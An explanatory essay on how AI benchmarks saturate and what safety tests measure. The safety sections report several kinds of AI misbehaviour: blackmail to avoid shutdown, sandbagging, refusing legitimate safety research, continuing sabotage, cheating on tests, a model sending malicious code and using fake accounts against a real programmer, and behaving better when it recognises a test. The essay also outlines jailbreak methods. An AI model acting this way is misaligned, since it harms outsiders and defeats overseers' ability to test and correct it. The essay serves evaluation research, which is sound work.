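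*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. This tally counts a problem as solved if any model has ever solved it, so each individual model may still score below 100%.

### New questions for every round

An organiser can use questions once and then publish them, instead of guarding them for years. The nonprofit First Proof (2026) does this with research mathematics. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own work but never published. For the third batch, in October 2026, five AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymous solutions.

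ProofCouncil, a harness that academics built around OpenAI's model, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system using Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 solved none and cost about $2,000.

Both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had solved two fewer problems in the second batch. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the best result in that batch at six or seven. Each batch has different problems, so the higher scores four months later may reflect easier problems rather than better models. Luck could also explain them, since a system with a steady 70% chance of solving each problem would solve at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. If First Proof also ran the older systems on each new batch, it could separate better models from easier problems.

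Grading also takes a lot of work, since experts have to read every solution from every new system. But they notice faults that a check of the final answer would miss. For example, they judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work.

### Questions written to beat the current models

A benchmark can also get harder as models improve. On the platform Dynabench, people write questions to fool a current model, and the questions that fool it go into the next round's data. *Dynabench* (2021) describes one earlier dataset built this way as a moving target that would not saturate as a fixed test does.

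Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) test this idea mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They assume that researchers can always train a model with only a small error rate, say 5%, on the current data. People then find cases that the model gets wrong and mix them into the data, and researchers train a new model on the mixture.

This works well at first. After three rounds there are three models, and their majority vote is wrong only where at least two of them are. If the starting data are close enough to the cases people care about, the error falls from about 5% to the order of 5% squared, or 0.25%.

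Later rounds may bring no further improvement, because a new model can get wrong what earlier ones got right. Suppose the mixture consists of the starting data and 19 batches of mistakes, in equal shares. Each batch is then 5% of the data, so a new model could get an entire old batch wrong and still meet its target of 5% error. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of proportions gets the error below the order of 0.25% (5% squared), however many rounds follow. Running several of these sequences and combining their results reduces the error to the order of 0.0125% (5% cubed), but requires much more data collection and organisation.

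The proof shows that progress can stall, not that it always will. The paper's simulations on two real datasets suggest that stalling may happen in practice. The proof also concerns models trained on the collected data, whereas a developer who only wants to test a finished model can still learn something from questions that the previous model got wrong. Label errors are a problem for both training and testing, because they build up in the data as faulty questions did in Humanity's Last Exam.

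Fooling a model also becomes harder as it improves. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports an experiment in which crowd workers tried to fool models with ordinary English sentences, over 20 rounds of 550 examples each. Their success rate stayed about the same against a model that never changed, but fell against one that the researchers kept updating. Such workers are much less useful for testing today's models, and specialists cost more.

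### New kinds of task and future events

Some designers replace the task itself. The first puzzles in the ARC-AGI series show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Later puzzles use harder rules, and the third version consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover.

A new format removes the benefit of practice on the old one, and it can test abilities that the old one left out, such as exploring an unfamiliar environment. But its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The first scores are also hard to interpret, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it has never practised that kind of task. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that have resisted saturation, though they acknowledge that many of the leaderboards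 they used leave out new models.

Another way to avoid leaked answers is to ask models to forecast events. The result of next month's election can't be in this month's training data, and no expert has to write an answer key. Forecasts are usually graded with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

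Forecasting tests are slow to produce results, and luck affects the scores. Suppose each event in a set has a true probability of 70%, and one model always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first model's average lead is only 0.01 points per question, and that lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 unrelated questions. Real questions are often related, since one war or recession can decide many of them at once. Questions also expire, because the training data of a later model may include the outcome. To compare a new model with an old one, the organiser has to give both of them new questions.

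### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved research problem has no known answer that could leak, and solving it is valuable in itself. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult from the ones still open in August 2026.

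Without an answer key, a grader needs another way to recognise a solution. Some earlier benchmarks require an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such object exists, the task is impossible. FrontierMath: Open Problems, one of these benchmarks, estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are impossible for this reason. Most open problems also don't fit this format, because they require a general proof. Adamczewski and Bloom require a proof or disproof in Lean, a formal language that software can check, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

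Writing a proof in Lean is extra work for the model, so it may solve a problem and still fail the test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of a famous conjecture about distances between points in the plane, which an OpenAI model had disproved. The original argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove an advanced result that the original could cite.

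Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In the first results, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
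| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the solutions to the last three problems cost more than $300, so whether the result was 3% or 7% depended on the budget. The full set of attempts cost more than $220,000.

Even these problems are wearing out quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Their solutions may now enter the training data of new models. Epoch AI can remove those problems and compare all models on the rest, but earlier models failed most of the rest, so the comparison will make them look worse than they were. Replacements are also getting scarcer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the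 Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

A fixed list of problems has an advantage over a company's announcements because it also shows the failures. OpenAI's October release included some of this information. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI classed 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Checking the rest by hand would take mathematicians a lot of work.

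### When the answer key is wrong and the model is right

Models now also find mistakes in the work of the experts who test them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for hard problems from current research whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own papers. One problem moves a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original authors about a day.

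The team kept problems even if models could solve them, because it wanted a fair sample of difficult calculations. This also avoided a problem with keeping only the questions that models fail, which tends to select those with wrong answer keys. To make grading automatic, the team supplied values for the symbols in each formula, so almost every answer was a number or a short list of numbers.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM-5.3 21. Each model had only one run, so the three-problem gap between the top two could easily be luck. Without web access, both solved 46. The test can still measure the progress of the weaker models, but a new model could beat GPT-6 Astra's 49 by only one problem.

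GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and correcting these showed that all of those answers were right.

Such reversals become more likely as models improve, by the same arithmetic as for difficulty filters. Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key. If it can solve 98% of the problems, about 72% of its disagreements with the key come from errors in the key. When a model that good disagrees with the key, an organiser should check the key before marking the answer wrong.

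However, checking only the disagreements would miss any case where an expert and GPT-6 Astra made the same mistake, because the grader would count the answer as correct and nobody would have a reason to look at it again. A second expert could catch the mistake by solving the problem without seeing either answer, but solving a typical problem in this set would take about a day.

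## What safety benchmarks measure

Safety benchmarks are harder to interpret than tests of mathematics or coding, where a higher score is better, because they measure three different things. Some test how a model behaves, including whether it is honest, treats people fairly and refuses harmful requests. Others test how well it resists people who try to trick it into helping them do harm. A third group tests whether it has dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. Even benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models differently, so "scores well on safety" means little unless you know which test was used.

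### Behaviour, misuse and dangerous ability

A well-known test of behaviour, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, makes the model an email assistant in a fictional organisation. In one version, its instructions tell it to serve American interests, and it learns from emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test counts how often the model threatens to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes typical reasoning, in which a model calls its plan "an ethical gray area" and goes ahead. Anthropic's shorter summary, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0%. The test can no longer show which of the newer Claude models behaves better.

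HarmBench tests resistance to misuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a list of 410 behaviours that violate laws or norms. The tester asks for each one using a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to get round the model's safety training. Some jailbreaks are templates written by people, often telling the model to play a character without rules. Others come from software, such as an attacking model that rewords the request until something works. A grader, usually another model, decides whether the response fulfils the request, and the score is the share of attacks that succeed.

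HarmBench is still a standard reference, but scores from different developers are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Developers use different attacks, graders and numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

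AISI tests models for dangerous hacking abilities with *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The score is the share of challenges it solves. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges in spring 2026. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

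A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure has many possible explanations. The model may have refused, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on two thirds of its WMDP questions about weapons and hacking. It may have run out of tokens, been run with a poor harness, or failed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* cites research in which leading models recognised sandbagging as an option.

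The ten failures could also be bad luck. A model with a 26% chance of completing the 32-step attack on each attempt would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. The failures are therefore weak evidence that an attacker who made more attempts would also fail.

Testers try to rule out these explanations by making the test easier for the model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute tests hacking "under deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. The score is still only a lower limit on what the model can do. It also doesn't measure how well the filters work, so testers have to check that separately with the filters on.

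### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a refusal test but be useless. Over-refusal tests such as OR-Bench measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that seem dangerous, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other.

Suppose two models get these results:

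| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% |
| Model B | 90% | 5% |

Model A scores higher if only refusals of harmful requests count. But if one request in a thousand is harmful and the same rates hold in use, out of a million requests Model A would refuse 50 more harmful ones than Model B and about 350,000 more harmless ones. The actual number of extra harmless requests refused would be smaller, because most harmless requests don't look dangerous. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is, since 50 sets of instructions for a weapon could do far more damage than 50 insults.

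Refusals can also make a model look well behaved on other tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models often refused to do legitimate safety research, which gave them fewer chances to sabotage it.

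AISI later tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, which refused such work much less often. Neither began any sabotage on its own, which is better evidence because these models had more opportunities to do so. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. To find out which benchmarks allow it, they first used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, to calculate a general capability score for each of 26 chat models.

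They put all twelve on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they used *principal component analysis*, a close relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results. It ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for a large one from the French company Mistral.

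Next they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. They reversed some of the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
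|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | responses that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with handwritten jailbreaks | resisting the attack | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
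| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more of the dangerous knowledge that WMDP measures. They did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what is right, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures what a model does when it plays a game.

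Even two halves of one benchmark can correlate differently with capability. Some BBQ questions, such as whether Maria or John is strong, can't be answered from the text. Others supply the missing fact to check that the model can read. Scores on the questions that supply the fact had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the reading check as a safety result. The difference in correlation may also help explain why overall BBQ accuracy looked so much like a reasoning score to Desai and colleagues.

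The choice of formula can have the same effect. Some researchers compare models' calibration using the Brier score, the usual measure in forecasting tests. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Yet their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

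Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is how often the model is right when it states that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration, and it is zero for both models. In the experiments, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

Ren and colleagues propose that every new safety benchmark be published with its capability correlation, and that designers look for measures like the one for calibration, which separate safety from general ability. They also propose that developers claim progress on safety only if a model improves more than its capability would predict. If greater capability alone would raise a score from 60 to 72 and the new model scores 75, safety work can account for only three points of the gain. In a companion post, *The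 bitter lesson for AI safety research*, they argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability alone will not solve.

One reply is that some safety properties ought to improve with capability. A medical chatbot that misreads fewer questions gives safer advice, and a safety test that didn't reflect that would be a bad test. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, and they write in their post that the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If that worked, correlations would rise because capable models had become safer. A better score on a safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability is therefore poor evidence of separate work on safety, but the improvement may still be real and useful.

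A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave random scores would also have a low correlation. With only 26 models, any correlation weaker than about 0.39 could be due to chance, including those for Discrim-Eval and handwritten jailbreaks.

The models in the study are also old, and the correlations can change. The companion post notes that TruthfulQA followed capability less closely among weaker models, and predicts the same may happen with sycophancy. But the general point has held up in newer tests. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking challenges, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI thinks the details of each model's training have a large effect.

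### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also raise a safety score by training on situations that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this at Anthropic with the blackmail scenario and two similar scenarios in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose main training text predated the publication of the blackmail test and so could not have described it.

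Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell much further when the responses in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well:

| Training material | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
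| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row comes from training on ordinary conversations in which a person asks for advice, for example about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. The person faces the dilemma, and the AI only gives advice. Training on these conversations worked as well on the test as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test.

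The two approaches differed more on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues consider training directly on the test risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

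The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's *constitution* (its statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The quality of the training material mattered, as well as how much it differed from the test. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Anthropic designed both the training and the audit, and an audit covers only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of.

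Researchers keep finding new kinds of misaligned behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A perfect score on the blackmail test would not have revealed any of these behaviours.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it can tell it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In early 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always recognised one of Apollo's scenarios as a test of *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Apollo compares this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they know someone is watching.

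One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a mixture of tests and real conversations and ask which are which. A model that always answers "test" would catch every test, so researchers also have to count the real conversations it mistakes for tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that in a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, models could often recognise tests but guessed "test" too often, and newer models had the same bias.

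Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. They can instead ask the model after the task what the task was for, but the question itself may prompt the suspicion.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can train a *probe*, a simple program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether it is treating a prompt as a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* used a probe to rate how realistic 371 role-playing prompts seemed. The researchers then rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, which raised the average rating by 30%, and compared the model's responses to both versions. This comparison tests whether awareness changes behaviour, which cannot be learned from counting how often a model says it suspects a test.

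*Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, also from 2025, reports that evaluation awareness increases with size among models that anyone can download. However, *Comparative analysis of black box methods* points out that the published methods differ too much for percentages from different studies to be compared directly.

### The UK institute's replays

In a July 2026 capture-the-flag test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network but instead targeted a real programmer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the programmer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

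In October AISI published a study of why this happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary that suggested or stated that the programmer was a real person unrelated to the test.

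After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A benchmark that only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was wrong would have made it look safe.

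Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why they held back in the other runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
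| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it found no workable way to attack, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. Claude Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its work, and its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

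The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time, so the measured level of awareness depends heavily on the method. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

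Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs. If it recognises 2% of tests, it has a 41% chance of behaving well in any one run and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of ten clean runs in a row, so ten clean runs would almost rule out such a model. If it recognises 95% of tests, the chance of ten clean runs is 74%, so a tester who saw them would learn very little about how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

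A model may also behave worse if it suspects that its surroundings are fake but not that its alignment is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. However, a model can be wrong in thinking that its surroundings are fake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems.

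Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. To make good behaviour more informative, testers need situations that models cannot recognise as tests. Souly and colleagues came close with a coding-assistant test that the models could not reliably distinguish from real use. But AISI could not rule out that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had avoided sabotage because they recognised the test.

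## Scores as thresholds in company policy and law

Developers and governments have to make decisions about models even when safety tests leave doubt. Many use a *threshold*, a result fixed in advance that commits the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer usually names the abilities that would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. It then explains how it will test for those abilities and how the results will affect its decisions about development and release.

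Nobody can stage a real attack to measure the risk, so the test has to approximate one. In one of the Forum's examples, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. If the rate rises from 10% to 25%, the experiment can't show whether 15 points is too much. The developer has to decide how large an increase is too much, preferably before seeing the result.

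An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold set in the policy, or if it had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Requiring some distance from the threshold leaves a margin for errors in the test.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A threshold fails when a harmless model crosses it, because the developer then delays a useful product or pays for safeguards the model doesn't need. It also fails when a dangerous model stays below it and reaches the public without enough protection.

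How cautious a developer should be depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a missed danger costs *M*, and the model has a probability *p* of being dangerous. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth adding when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, rather than wait for proof.

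Faults in the test can cause either error. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks:

| Fault | Tasks the model can solve | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | correct alarm |
| Grader rejects a tenth of correct solutions | 65% | 58.5% | missed danger |
| Model refuses a fifth of the tasks it could solve | 65% | 52% | missed danger |
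| Answers have leaked for a fifth of the tasks it can't solve | 55% | 64% | false alarm |

Weak elicitation lowers scores, so evaluators are more likely to miss dangers. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore gives two forecasts for each of three agent benchmarks, including the hacking test Cybench. The lower forecast is for a basic agent, and the higher one is for an agent with improved tools, prompts and software. Models would reach any given threshold sooner under the higher forecast, and an attacker could make the same improvements.

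An easy test can help rule out a danger. If a model fails an easy hacking test despite a serious effort to draw out its abilities, it is probably not a dangerous hacker. A pass shows only that the developer needs a harder test, so the easy test stops being useful once every new model passes it.

Graders can also disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Caban proposes that scores used in release decisions come from graders whose agreement reaches 0.80 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular problems, so the share may differ in the field as a whole. Agreement alone isn't enough, because graders can agree perfectly about responses to a badly designed task.

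### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can oversee them. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach one by fully automating entry-level AI research, and the other by dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, provides for published risk reports and reviews by outsiders.

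In a May review of that month's risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and how coarse the questions were, and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. (Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.)

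By July the threshold was defined numerically. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI, rather than to more computing power or other resources.

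In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

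METR published a fuller study in November, after eleven weeks at the company. Its main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures for the rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate:

| Measurement | Estimate | Range |
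|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other methods of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |
| METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The threshold of 2 falls near the middle of the confidence interval, so the measurement leaves roughly even odds that Anthropic had crossed it. At even odds, the formula for weighing the two errors favours acting unless a false alarm would do at least as much harm as a missed danger.

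The comparison period also affects the result. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had progressed faster for part of that period, the ratio under the policy would be lower. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's caution that unusually slow earlier progress, or models fitted too closely to the benchmarks, could have raised its estimate.

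Outsiders who followed only released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models' scores could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. METR's scores for unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that explanation. A regulator who relied on public leaderboards would have learned of the acceleration later than the company did.

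METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, some of them estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight. They are also less inconsistent with a figure of 2 than they seem, because people's work is only one of the things that research needs. Cotra uses a simple formula for the rate at which researchers find better methods:

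progress = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

Cotra thinks methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. With the same computing power, doubling the rate of improvement requires four times as much work from researchers, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows why a threshold has to specify what should double, since researchers could be working twice as fast long before the company's overall progress doubled.

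On November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document published a day earlier said Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier document was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

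A company that acts on expectations doesn't have to wait for a measurement that may come too late, and benchmarks are becoming less useful for these decisions. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score, and another company with the same data could expect slower progress and do nothing.

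### What Anthropic proposes to measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

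In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. He values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, in which developers might train the model on tasks like those in a benchmark.

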